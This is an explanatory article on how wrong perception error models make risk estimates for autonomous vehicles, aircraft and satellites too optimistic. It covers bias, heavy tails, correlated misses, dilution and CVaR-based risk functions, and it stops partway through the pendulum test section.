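# Robust risk functions for perception systems whose error model is wrong

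## Perception errors, error models and risk functions

A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images or laser range measurements, into an estimate of the world around a machine. A controller then acts on that estimate, for example by braking a car or turning an aircraft. The estimate is never exactly right. To work out how much harm its errors could do, engineers usually model them as a probability distribution and apply a risk function to it. If the distribution is wrong, the calculation can make a dangerous machine look safe. A robust risk function still gives a usable measure of danger when the real errors differ from the ones its designer assumed.

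### The perception-control loop

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) divides the machine's operation into a repeating cycle. Its main application is an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft. At each step the world has a true state, s, which includes the other aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speed and the time left before the two lose horizontal separation. The camera produces an observation, o, and the perception system, f, converts it into an estimated state, ŝ = f(o). The controller, g, uses this estimate to choose an action, u = g(ŝ), which is to climb, descend or carry on. The world then moves to a new state, s′, with a probability T(s′ | s, u) that depends on the true state and the action, and the camera takes its next image.

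Estimates drive actions, actions change the state, and the new state produces new estimates. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A wrong estimate does harm only through the action it triggers, and that action also helps determine the state in which the next error occurs.

The perception error is the difference between the state the perception system reports and the true state, ε = ŝ − s. For a distance, the error is a signed number. For a list of surrounding objects, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020) describe four types of error in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*: the system misses an object, reports one that does not exist, assigns an object to the wrong class, or gets one of its parameters wrong, such as its position.

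An error model (or nominal model) is the assumed probability distribution of perception errors, π(ε | s), which may depend on the state s. The true error distribution is the one the deployed system produces. Any difference between the two is misspecification. An error model lets engineers analyze the system without images. They draw an error from the model, add it to the true state, and feed the sum to the controller.

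### A car and a stopped object

Suppose a car approaching a stationary object estimates the distance once and plans to stop 1.5 m short of the object's estimated position. Let ε be the estimated distance minus the true distance, in metres. The remaining gap is then 1.5 − ε metres. An underestimate leaves a larger gap than planned, which at worst makes the stop awkward. An overestimate reduces the gap, and the car hits the object if the error exceeds 1.5 m.

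The designer assumes that ε is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m, so the margin is three standard deviations wide. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations with probability 0.00135, so the model predicts a collision in about one approach in 740.

Safety requirements often take the form of a chance constraint, which requires the probability of an unsafe event to stay below a stated limit. The car passes with a limit of 0.002 but fails with a limit of 0.001, in which case the designer would have to widen the margin to about 1.55 m. Both results rest entirely on the assumptions that the perception error is normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m, and the calculation uses no data from measured collisions.

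The example uses a single distance estimate to keep the arithmetic short. A real car would measure the distance repeatedly as it approached, and the errors in successive measurements would be correlated.

### Where error models come from

The best-grounded error models come from an existing perception system. Engineers run it on data with known ground truth, record its errors, and fit a distribution to them. Corso and colleagues trained an ordinary object detector as a baseline and ran it on 10,000 simulated images, with the other aircraft's positions spread evenly over the state space. They recorded whether the detector found the aircraft in each image, then fitted a small neural network that predicts the probability of detection from the vertical separation and the time to loss of horizontal separation. They acknowledge that the procedure is awkward because it is meant to help design a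 better perception system, which will not make the same errors as the baseline.

Where no such data exist, a designer can take an accuracy figure from a sensor's specification or from earlier publications and treat it as a standard deviation. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a simulation study of cars that share their detections by radio, gives satellite positioning a zero-mean Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 m, taken from an earlier source. For the cars' own sensors, it uses Gaussian noise whose spread depends on the distance to the object. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to each detected object's position, speed and heading. It also adopts the 2 m figure from previous work, but tries values up to 5 m as well. Such an accuracy figure describes the typical size of an error but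 not how often very large errors occur, and in the stopping example only very large errors cause collisions.

Other error models are simply assumed, perhaps based on experience. Corso and colleagues assumed Gaussian errors with mean zero for a second test problem, in which a motor must keep a pendulum upright with the help of a camera. They made the distribution wider for angular velocity than for angle, because velocity is harder to estimate from two successive images. A zero mean is somewhat suspect in any error model, since it rules out a sensor that consistently overestimates. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a bounded bias in its error model, along with random noise and sudden jumps.

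### Perception Error Models

The most developed technique of the fitted kind is the Perception Error Model (PEM), a component for driving simulators. It receives the true list of objects around the car and returns the list that the car's sensors and perception software might have produced, errors included. The driving software then responds to the returned list. Piazzoni and colleagues proposed the PEM in 2020 with hand-made examples, and *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) fits the model to data.

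To build an error model, they used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving recordings, each 20 seconds long, in which human annotators have marked the true positions of objects twice a second. They replayed the recordings through the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and matched each object that Apollo reported to an annotated one if the two were within 10 m of each other. They then divided the car's surroundings into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 m deep, and split each cell into four bands by how much of the object was visible from the car. The model represents the effects of range and occlusion by giving every combination of cell and visibility band its own error distribution.

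Each such distribution has seven parameters. Two describe missed detections as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present one. They are the probability that an object detected in the last frame stays detected and the probability that a missed object reappears. The chain can produce long runs of misses, which would almost never occur if detection in each frame were independent. The other five describe a Gaussian error in the range and bearing of a detected object: two means, two spreads and a correlation. The means need not be zero, so the errors in a cell can be biased. Some cells contain few objects or none, so their parameters are educated guesses. A smoothing procedure pulls each parameter towards the values in neighbouring cells and gives an empty cell their average.

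Simulating the sensors themselves takes a lot of computation, because a synthetic camera has to generate images at the full resolution and frame rate of the real one. Perception software also often behaves differently on synthetic images than on real ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, estimate that rendering and processing images increases computation by an order of magnitude. They also argue that photorealism may be unnecessary, because a simulation is good enough for judging risk if the stand-in for the detector makes errors in the same situations as the real one.

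That condition is hard to meet. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained their own PEM on 37,498 labelled obstacles from KITTI, another public driving dataset, using vehicle type, occlusion, position and orientation as inputs. They concede that these inputs probably do not explain all the variation in detection, since weather, time of day and reflections from the road also affect it. Neither their PEM nor the one fitted to Apollo can simulate the detection of a nonexistent object, because both apply errors only to objects that exist. Validation is also difficult. Piazzoni and colleagues hold that a PEM is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system, and for a model tuned on real data, checking this properly requires physical tests. The cheaper alternative is to compare the simulated errors with the recorded ones, which they call arguably less effective.

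PEMs are now used in mathematical analysis as well as simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang et al., 2025) models missed detections as a Markov chain and measurement noise as Gaussian, then derives conditions under which a car-following controller remains stable. Any such result is proved only for the modelled errors.

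### Randomness and ignorance

The stopping example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the designer's model is exactly right, the next error is unpredictable and may be 0.2 m or −0.7 m. This randomness is called aleatory uncertainty. The designer may also doubt the 0.5 m or the Gaussian shape. This is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance of the distribution itself. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that someone who knew the distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, though outcomes would still vary.

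More data reduce ignorance about an error model's parameters, but not the randomness of the errors themselves. A designer who records thousands of approaches will estimate the standard deviation more precisely, but individual errors will scatter as widely as before. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against the common mistake of treating the shrinking error bar on an estimated rate as a measure of the randomness of single events, when it reflects only knowledge of a parameter.

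The boundary between the two depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks random until someone knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, missed detections look more random in a model that ignores occlusion than in one that records it.

The collision probability of 0.00135 accounts only for randomness. A designer who measures an error spread of 0.5 m over twenty approaches gets the same figure as one who measures 0.5 m over twenty thousand, but has far less reason to trust it.

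### From accuracy to risk

Developers normally grade perception systems by average accuracy, using measures such as precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system reports). Both measures count every object equally. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, contrast a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car with a vehicle 50 m behind it, driving in the opposite direction. Missing either lowers recall by the same amount, but only missing the pedestrian is dangerous.

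The sign of an error matters as well as its size. When the pendulum of Corso and colleagues leans 0.2 radians to one side, an error of +0.2 makes the lean look twice as large, but the controller still pushes in the right direction. An error of −0.2 makes the pendulum look upright, so the controller applies no torque and the pendulum keeps falling. A standard squared-error score penalises both errors equally. Some newer driving metrics take direction into account. For example, *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) classes a large distance error as unsafe when the system places the object farther away than it is, which is also the dangerous direction for the car with the 1.5 m margin.

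The timing of perception errors also affects safety. In their 2020 simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues had a car follow another vehicle while their error model made the leading vehicle vanish at random from the list of detected objects. The share of runs without a collision rose with the frequency of detection up to about 75 per cent and then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and a car with poor detection could still avoid a crash if each gap was short. With a jaywalking pedestrian, brief interruptions in tracking were dangerous. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but kept losing the track, so each detection could count as a new person. Without a continuous track, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the crossing or brake. The team designed this case to resemble the failure behind a fatal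 crash of an experimental vehicle in March 2018.

Better perception can lead to worse decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran a detector at low and high image resolution and compared the resulting braking commands. The higher resolution changed their measure of braking error in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. Across several datasets and controllers, between 34 and 62 per cent of such changes were for the worse. In one frame, the detector used the sharper image to find a bus that the car needed to slow down for. In another, it found a bus outside the car's path, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard unnecessarily. Cong and Luong scored each decision separately, so their results do not show how the differences would accumulate in a closed loop.

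The aircraft experiment tested the detector in closed-loop simulation. Corso and colleagues retrained it with extra weight on dangerous errors and extra images of the situations where errors matter most. Precision rose from 0.78 to 0.79 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39, but both changes were well within the variation between training runs. Near mid-air collisions still fell by 37 per cent in 1,000 simulated encounters, because the new detector's errors shifted to less dangerous situations.

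A risk function, ρ(s, ε), gives the danger of making a particular perception error ε in a particular state s. For the stopping car, it is 0 if the overestimate is at most 1.5 m and 1 if it is larger. Its average over the designer's error model is 0.00135, the probability under that model of an overestimate larger than 1.5 m. For the aircraft, the danger of missing the intruder depends on what happens afterwards. With plenty of time left, a miss adds little danger because the camera will have more chances. With almost no time left, a miss also adds little because the aircraft will collide whether or not the detector finds the intruder. The added danger peaks in between, when there is just enough time for an avoidance manoeuvre if the detection comes now. The risk function therefore depends on future errors, and it uses the error model to predict how many more chances the camera will have and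 how likely it is to keep missing the intruder.

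## How a wrong error model understates danger

The stopping car's collision probability of 0.00135 can be many times too low if the designer is wrong about the spread, mean or shape of the error distribution.

### Spread and bias

If the true standard deviation is 0.75 m instead of 0.5 m, the 1.5 m margin is only two standard deviations wide. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by that much with probability 0.0228, so the car hits the object in about one approach in 44, 17 times as often as the designer expects.

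A bias can increase the risk just as much. If the spread is 0.5 m as assumed but the system overestimates distances by 0.5 m on average, a further overestimate of 1 m causes a collision. That is two standard deviations, so the collision probability is again 0.0228. With both the bias and the larger spread, the probability is 0.091.

Mistakes this large would probably show up in a modest amount of data, but smaller ones might not. If a designer measures a spread of 0.5 m over twenty approaches, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.08 m, so the true spread could easily be 0.6 m. The collision probability would then be 0.0062, more than four times the original figure. A 20 per cent mistake in the spread matters this much because collisions come from the tail of the distribution, where a Gaussian curve falls steeply.

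### Heavy tails

The designer may get the error's mean and spread right but its shape wrong. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a symmetric bell curve like the Gaussian, but it produces extreme values far more often. The table compares the two distributions, each with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

| Overestimate larger than | Gaussian | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
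|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m (2 standard deviations) | 0.0228 | 0.0203 |
| 1.5 m (3 standard deviations) | 0.00135 | 0.0069 |
| 2.5 m (5 standard deviations) | 0.00000029 | 0.0016 |

The t distribution gives about 5 times the Gaussian probability at three standard deviations and over 5,000 times at five, but slightly less than the Gaussian probability at two. A designer who checked the Gaussian model by counting errors above 1 m would find slightly fewer than the model predicts and might conclude that it was conservative.

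Heavy tails also require larger safety margins. To meet a limit of 0.001, the car needs a margin of about 1.55 m if the errors are Gaussian and about 2.95 m if they follow the t distribution. Recorded data may not be enough to tell which distribution is right. Under the t distribution, an overestimate above 2.5 m occurs about once in 620 approaches, so a record of 1,000 approaches has roughly a one in five chance of containing none.

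### Misses that come in runs

Suppose a detector misses an object in 10 per cent of frames, and the car crashes if the detector misses it in all of the last three frames in which braking would still help. If the misses are independent, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of scenes are hard, perhaps because of glare, and that the detector misses the object in 90 per cent of frames in those scenes. The overall miss rate stays at 10 per cent if the detector misses about 8.4 per cent of frames in the other scenes. The hard scenes contribute 0.02 × 0.9³ = 0.0146 to the crash probability, and the others contribute 0.0006. The total is about 0.015, which is fifteen times the figure under independence, although the miss rate per frame is the same.

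More time to react helps much less than the independent model implies. With six frames instead of three, that model gives a crash probability of 0.000001. The true probability is 0.0106, because in a hard scene each extra frame lowers the crash probability by only a tenth.

A Markov chain, such as the one in the Perception Error Models of Piazzoni and colleagues, does better but can still greatly underestimate the probability of repeated misses. The chain predicts each frame from only the one before it, whereas the glare lasts for the whole scene. Fitted to all these scenes together, the chain would give a miss a 23 per cent chance of following another miss. It would then put the probability of three misses in a row at 0.0053, about a third of the true value, and of six in a row at 0.000065, about 1/160 of the true value.

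The March 2018 crash that Piazzoni and colleagues imitated in simulation involved an error that lasted for seconds. An automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At its approach speed of 45 mph, the car would cover about 110 m in that time, far more than it needed to stop. The system kept tracking her until the crash, but it classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly.

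According to the NTSB findings quoted by Streetsblog USA (2019), the changing labels prevented a correct prediction. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking with each new label and so did not recognise that the pedestrian was moving into the car's path. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed not to use emergency braking merely to soften an impact, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash.

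An error model that drew an independent classification error in each frame would give such a sequence a probability of almost zero. In Tempe the errors had a common cause, a pedestrian crossing where the designers did not expect one, and that cause lasted as long as she was in the road.

### Sensors that fail together

The Tempe car carried lidar (a laser range sensor), radar and cameras. Engineers fit several kinds of sensor partly so that one can detect what another misses. Multiplying the sensors' miss rates gives the chance that they all miss the same object only if their misses are independent. Under that assumption, two sensors that each miss one object in 1,000 would both miss the same object once in a million.

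Suppose instead that in one scene in 1,000, conditions cause each of the two sensors to miss 90 per cent of objects. Each sensor can still have an overall miss rate of one in 1,000 if it almost never fails in other scenes. The probability that both miss the object is now 0.00081, about 800 times the product of their miss rates. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and the hard scenes of the earlier example, the factor for two sensors is only 2.3, so assuming independence can do the most harm when the individual sensors are very good.

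The cause can be software that all the sensors share. In the Tempe crash, the common weak point was the software that classified what the sensors had detected and predicted its movement. A fourth sensor feeding the same software might have changed little.

### From perception errors to crash rates

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses the error rate of a car's perception system to estimate how often the car will crash. It multiplies the rate of dangerous perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a collision, then adds up the products for different speeds and types of error. The inverse of the total is the mean time between failures (MTBF), here the average number of driving hours between collisions.

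Drivers spend about 20 per cent of their time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead would be dangerous, according to an estimate from drone recordings of German motorways. In these situations, the vehicle ahead is braking, or is close enough and slow enough for a collision within five seconds. To match human drivers, who have roughly one severe accident in 100,000 hours, an automated car could therefore make about five severe misses in that time.

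The multiplication is valid only if misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. If every miss fell within the dangerous 20 per cent of driving, the crash rate would be five times the calculated one. For a situation that takes up 1 per cent of driving, it could be 100 times the calculated one. The 20 per cent figure is also based on human drivers, and Oboril and colleagues warn that an automated car might get into dangerous situations more or less often.

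The paper tests the method on a lidar-based detector from academic research, using 1.4 hours of recorded driving. The detector made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The paper counts each frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (misprinted as "errors/second") and 0.4 hours between collisions. Counting each miss as one error would give about 2.3 hours. The detector falls far short of the target either way, and the two results differ only because of how the method treats time. The paper acknowledges this flaw, noting that in 1,000 frames, one miss lasting 500 frames and a hundred misses lasting five frames each produce the same error rate, though the danger is very different.

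*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models the car as moving through a sequence of states. Hazards appear at random, about 18 seconds apart on average, and the car either recognises each one at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may end in an accident, disappear, or be noticed late. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of motorway driving is almost 2 per cent. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the chance is about 8 per cent. Assuming a miss rate five times too low therefore understates the accident risk by a factor of about four. Both miss rates are optimistic compared with the one in 100 that the paper cites from earlier work.

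They also varied how long the car overlooked a hazard and saw no effect on safety. This is weak evidence that duration is unimportant, because their model gives every overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident, however long the car overlooks it. In the car-following simulations of Piazzoni and colleagues, duration did appear to affect safety.

### Errors that change with conditions

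An error distribution measured over all conditions can be accurate on average but badly wrong in each condition. Suppose one approach in ten takes place in fog, and the stopping car's error has a standard deviation of 1 m in fog and 0.41 m in clear air. The overall standard deviation is still 0.5 m, so a designer who fits a single Gaussian calculates a collision probability of 0.00135, as before. The true probability is 0.0068 on average, and in fog it is 0.067, or one approach in 15. If the operator moves the car to a coast where half of all approaches are foggy, the average rises to 0.033 without any change to the car.

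Making the error model depend on visibility would fix the calculation, but for the car to benefit on the road, it also has to recognise when visibility is poor. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating this ability in Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. It opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that closed the first stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

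Tesla's FSD includes software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that an update to the software might have affected three of the nine listed crashes.

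The investigation has since moved to an engineering analysis, which NHTSA's opening document (2026) estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the system's maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and asked which conditions the system cannot recognise (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The answers would supply much of what an error model for poor visibility needs. Soha's press report *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật* (September 2026) still described the analysis as the last step before a recall decision.

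The nine crashes suggest that a car's errors can grow in ordinary weather without the car detecting it. They are not enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the distance driven in poor visibility. NHTSA also suspects that limitations in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

The error rate may also depend on the kind of object ahead. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. WardsAuto reports that neither car braked automatically, and the NTSB concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed. In one crash, at night, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a car stopped in the middle lane. Spotlight PA (2026) reports a concern that some such systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles.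 If so, a detection rate averaged over all traffic, most of it moving, would be a poor guide to the danger in the stopping example.

### Errors that the model leaves out

Omitting an error type from the model effectively sets its probability to zero. Neither of the fitted Perception Error Models includes phantom objects, so a simulation that uses either model shows no danger from braking for them.

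Leaving false alarms out of an error model sometimes does little harm. On the motorways that Oboril and colleagues studied, a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the car behind, at 130 km/h, was less than 20 m away. When Popov and colleagues added false alarms to their model, the accident probability barely changed.

Their first calculations left out accidents from hazards the car recognises at once. When they gave each such hazard about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an accident, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent. The car meets well over a million hazards in that time and recognises nearly all of them, so even a tiny chance of mishandling one adds up. The omitted failure was in the car's response, not its perception, but the arithmetic would be the same for any rare perception error that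 can occur at every hazard.

The Tempe crash also involved an omission. According to the NTSB report, quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system detected the woman early and kept tracking her, so it would have scored well that night under an error model limited to missed objects and wrong positions, and more data on missed objects would not have exposed the omission.

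### When assuming larger errors hides danger

A cautious designer might therefore enter a larger standard deviation than the data suggest. This always raises the computed risk for the stopping car but can lower it for other tasks.

Suppose a car is about to pass a post. It estimates that the sideways gap between its path and the post is 1 m, and it will hit the post if the true gap is less than 0.5 m on either side. The computed collision probability is 0.006 if the estimate's standard deviation is 0.2 m, 0.24 if it is 1 m, and only 0.08 if it is 5 m. The probability peaks at a standard deviation of about 0.95 m, and any further increase lowers it. A designer who measured a standard deviation of 1 m but entered 5 m to be careful would therefore cut the computed risk to a third.

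This fall is known as dilution. As the standard deviation grows, the probability spreads over a wider range of possible gaps, so the fixed 1 m collision zone contains less of it. Once the standard deviation is large enough, the estimated gap has little effect on the result. With a standard deviation of 5 m, even an estimated gap of zero gives a collision probability of only 0.08, so the computed chance of passing safely is at least 92 per cent whatever the sensor reports.

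Dilution does not occur for the stopping car because its collision zone has no far edge: any overestimate above 1.5 m causes a crash. Widening the error distribution therefore puts more of it in the collision zone. The computed probability rises from 0.00135 at a standard deviation of 0.5 m to 0.38 at 5 m, and approaches one half as the standard deviation grows further.

### Satellites and false confidence

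The best-studied case of dilution comes from spaceflight. When two satellites are due to pass close together, operators estimate both orbits from tracking data and compute the probability of a collision. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) analyse this calculation in terms of R, the combined radius of the two objects, and S, the standard deviation of their estimated separation at closest approach. If S is the same in both directions perpendicular to the line of approach, the calculated probability can be at most 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), which it reaches when the estimated separation is zero.

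When S is ten times R, this ceiling is 0.5 per cent, so the analyst will compute at least 99.5 per cent confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Such ratios are common because satellites are metres across, while the uncertainty in their separation is usually hundreds of metres.

Operators set low alarm thresholds because they know that small probabilities matter. A NASA group treated any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch a real head-on collision 91.2 per cent of the time when the uncertainty S is ten times the combined radius R, and 64.8 per cent of the time when S is twenty times R. When S exceeds about 34 times R, the threshold would never catch one, because the highest probability the calculation can produce is below 0.00044. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, the alarm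 cannot sound until the uncertainty falls below about 170 m.

The tracking errors in these calculations follow exactly the distribution that the analyst assumes. Balch and colleagues therefore blame the use of probability to represent ignorance of a fixed fact, rather than a wrong error model. If a faulty thruster gave a large random push to one of two satellites on a collision course, a collision really would become less likely. But recomputing the same orbits from worse data lowers the computed probability without moving either satellite. Because probabilities must add up to one, any probability the analyst does not assign to "collision" goes to "no collision", and none can be left uncommitted.

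Their false confidence theorem generalises the point. Suppose an analyst uses data to assign an unknown quantity a probability density that is never infinite. Then, whatever the quantity's true value, some false proposition will almost always receive almost complete confidence, however strictly "almost" is defined. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the density can put hardly any probability in it. The proposition that the quantity lies outside this region is false, yet it receives nearly all the probability.

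Balch and colleagues concede that nobody would ask about a region chosen in this way. The theorem does not show that any particular practical question suffers from false confidence. Showing that takes a separate calculation, like the one for the alarm threshold. For satellites, they propose drawing an uncertainty region around each predicted position and manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap, which caps the risk of missing a real collision at a level the operator chooses.

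Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the diagnosis for the standard Bayesian calculation but do not think analysts must give up distributions. They would derive one directly for the distance between the satellites, so that statements based on it have the right error rate over repeated measurements. The Bayesian calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats all positions as equally plausible before any measurement, and then converts positions into distances. There are far more positions at large distances than at small ones, so the conversion raises the calculated probability of a miss.

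Cunen and colleagues tested the Bayesian method and the confidence distribution on satellites that only just collide, with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true distance of 1.99. As the measurement noise grew, the Bayesian method assigned a higher and higher probability to a miss. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95 per cent confidence in only about 5 per cent of the simulated data sets. In one example, with a measured distance of 5.00 and a noise level of 2.50, the confidence distribution gave a collision 22 per cent confidence, while the Bayesian method gave it just under 5 per cent. The confidence distribution's better performance here is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some false proposition gets too much confidence. Cunen and colleagues also point out that expert analysts already know about dilution and use the computed probability to pick out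 dangerous encounters, not to certify safe ones.

Many Bayesians see no paradox. Space is large and satellites are small, so someone who knows little about two orbits should think a collision unlikely, just as someone who knows nothing about a lottery draw should expect to lose. On this view, the theorem's proof picks a tiny region around the true value, and it is unsurprising that so small a region has a low probability. These Bayesians hold that poor data do harm by failing to reveal the rare collision, and that the remedy is either better tracking or keeping satellites farther apart, which requires many unnecessary manoeuvres.

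The two sides count different things. If the prior matches the real population of encounters, about one in 200 of the pairs assigned a collision probability of 0.5 per cent will collide, and the Bayesian calculation is correct. But an analyst who acts only above 0.5 per cent may miss every pair that will collide, and Balch and colleagues are right that this is a bad alarm. The share of collisions missed matters more to an operator deciding when to manoeuvre, though a Bayesian who weighed the consequences of a collision against those of a manoeuvre could also justify acting at a much lower probability.

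All of these methods assume that the distribution of measurement errors is known, so the Bayesian defence of low probabilities does not apply when a designer enters a spread of 5 m for a sensor whose true spread is 1 m. The computed probability of 0.08 is wrong, because the correct error model gives 0.24 with the same flat prior.

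## Computing a risk function from an assumed error model

In the stopping example, a single error decides whether the car crashes, so one tail probability measures the danger. An aircraft that checks its camera every second makes dozens of errors in one encounter, and the danger of each depends on the errors that follow. Corso and colleagues compute a risk function for this harder case.

### Errors as a random policy

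The method uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a cost C(s, a), and a discount factor that can give later costs less weight. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a random policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

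Normally the actions in an MDP are the controller's. Corso and colleagues keep the controller fixed and treat the perception error as the action, so the error model π(ε | s) becomes a random policy. When the error is ε, the controller receives the estimate s + ε and responds with g(s + ε). The probability of the next state is therefore

T(s′ | s, g(s + ε)).

Engineers can therefore evaluate the closed loop with existing methods for evaluating policies.

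The designer also has to choose a cost. For the pendulum, the cost is the angle from the vertical after 20 time steps, and an angle of more than π/4 radians (45 degrees) counts as a failure. For the aircraft, it is 150 minus the vertical separation in metres when horizontal separation is lost.

### Working backwards from the end

Ordinary dynamic programming finds the average future cost in each state by working backwards from the last step. Distributional dynamic programming does the same but keeps the whole distribution of future cost at every step.

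The earlier detector misses the object independently in 10 per cent of frames, and a crash occurs if it misses in all of the last three useful frames. A crash has a cost of 1, and any other outcome has a cost of 0. After misses in all three frames, the cost is 1. After misses in the first two, one frame remains, so the future cost is 1 with probability 0.1. After a miss in the first, two frames remain, so the probability is 0.01. For each of the first two frames, the cost distribution is a mixture of the distributions for a miss and a detection in the next frame, weighted by their probabilities under the error model.

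The pendulum calculation has the same form with many more entries. Corso and colleagues divided the angle and the angular velocity into 41 values each, and the future cost into 50. For every combination of state and error, the program computes the controller's response to the wrong estimate and the resulting state. It then averages the cost distributions stored for that resulting state, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding next error. All 20 steps took less than a minute on one ordinary processor, and the aircraft calculation took under ten seconds.

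Those times depend on the problems being small. Each added state variable multiplies the size of the table, so a street with a dozen moving objects would need an approximation instead. Corso and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

The last step turns each distribution into one number, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0 it is the average over all outcomes, at α = 0.9 it is the average over the worst tenth, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the cost of the worst outcome. The risk function ρ(s, ε) is the CVaR of the total future cost after error ε in state s, with all later errors drawn from the error model.

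In the three-frame example, a miss in the first frame has an average future cost of 0.01. At α = 0.9 the risk is 0.1, because the crashes all fall in the worst tenth of outcomes and make up a tenth of them. At α = 0.99 the risk is 1, as high as for a miss in the last frame. Once the program has stored the distributions, changing α takes very little computation.

The CVaR here applies to the whole future cost. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead applies it to the cost of each step separately, in problems where the machine knows the state only through noisy observations. Existing planning software can use this new cost without any other change. But the paper acknowledges that the step-by-step version may underestimate the risk of the whole journey when costs are strongly correlated over time.

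### Two uses in training

The risk function can enter the training loss, the score that training tries to minimise. If L is the ordinary loss, the new one is

L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s),

where λ sets the weight of the risk term. The ordinary loss pushes every error towards zero, and the risk term pushes the remaining errors in the safer direction. This differs from penalising all errors more heavily in dangerous states. If every error in a state carries the same risk, the new term has no effect on training there, however dangerous the state is.

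Training works by following gradients, which a table does not supply in a convenient form. For the pendulum, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to imitate the table. The aircraft detector posed a similar problem because its final output is a yes or a no. They used its confidence score, p̂, to interpolate between the risk of a detection and the risk of a miss:

p̂ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p̂)ρ(s, 1).

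A rise in confidence then reduces the loss most in the states where a detection makes the most difference.

The second use is to decide which training data to collect. Each state receives the weight

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0),

where the maximum is over all errors in the model. This is the gap between the worst possible error and no error at all. It is small where mistakes are harmless and also where nothing can help, such as when the pendulum is already falling too fast for its weak motor. Corso and colleagues drew training examples with probability proportional to this weight. The probability of the present error does not enter the weight directly, so a designer who gets it wrong loses little. The range of errors in the model matters much more, since an error outside it can never be the maximum.

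### The pendulum test

Corso and colleagues tested each use separately on the pendulum. For the risk term, they trained networks on 10,000 noisy images spread evenly over the state space. For the data weight, they allowed only 50 training examples, so the choice of examples would matter. They ran each network through 100 simulations of up to 500 time steps and measured how long the pendulum stayed up. The table gives the mean number of steps to failure over five training runs, with its standard error.

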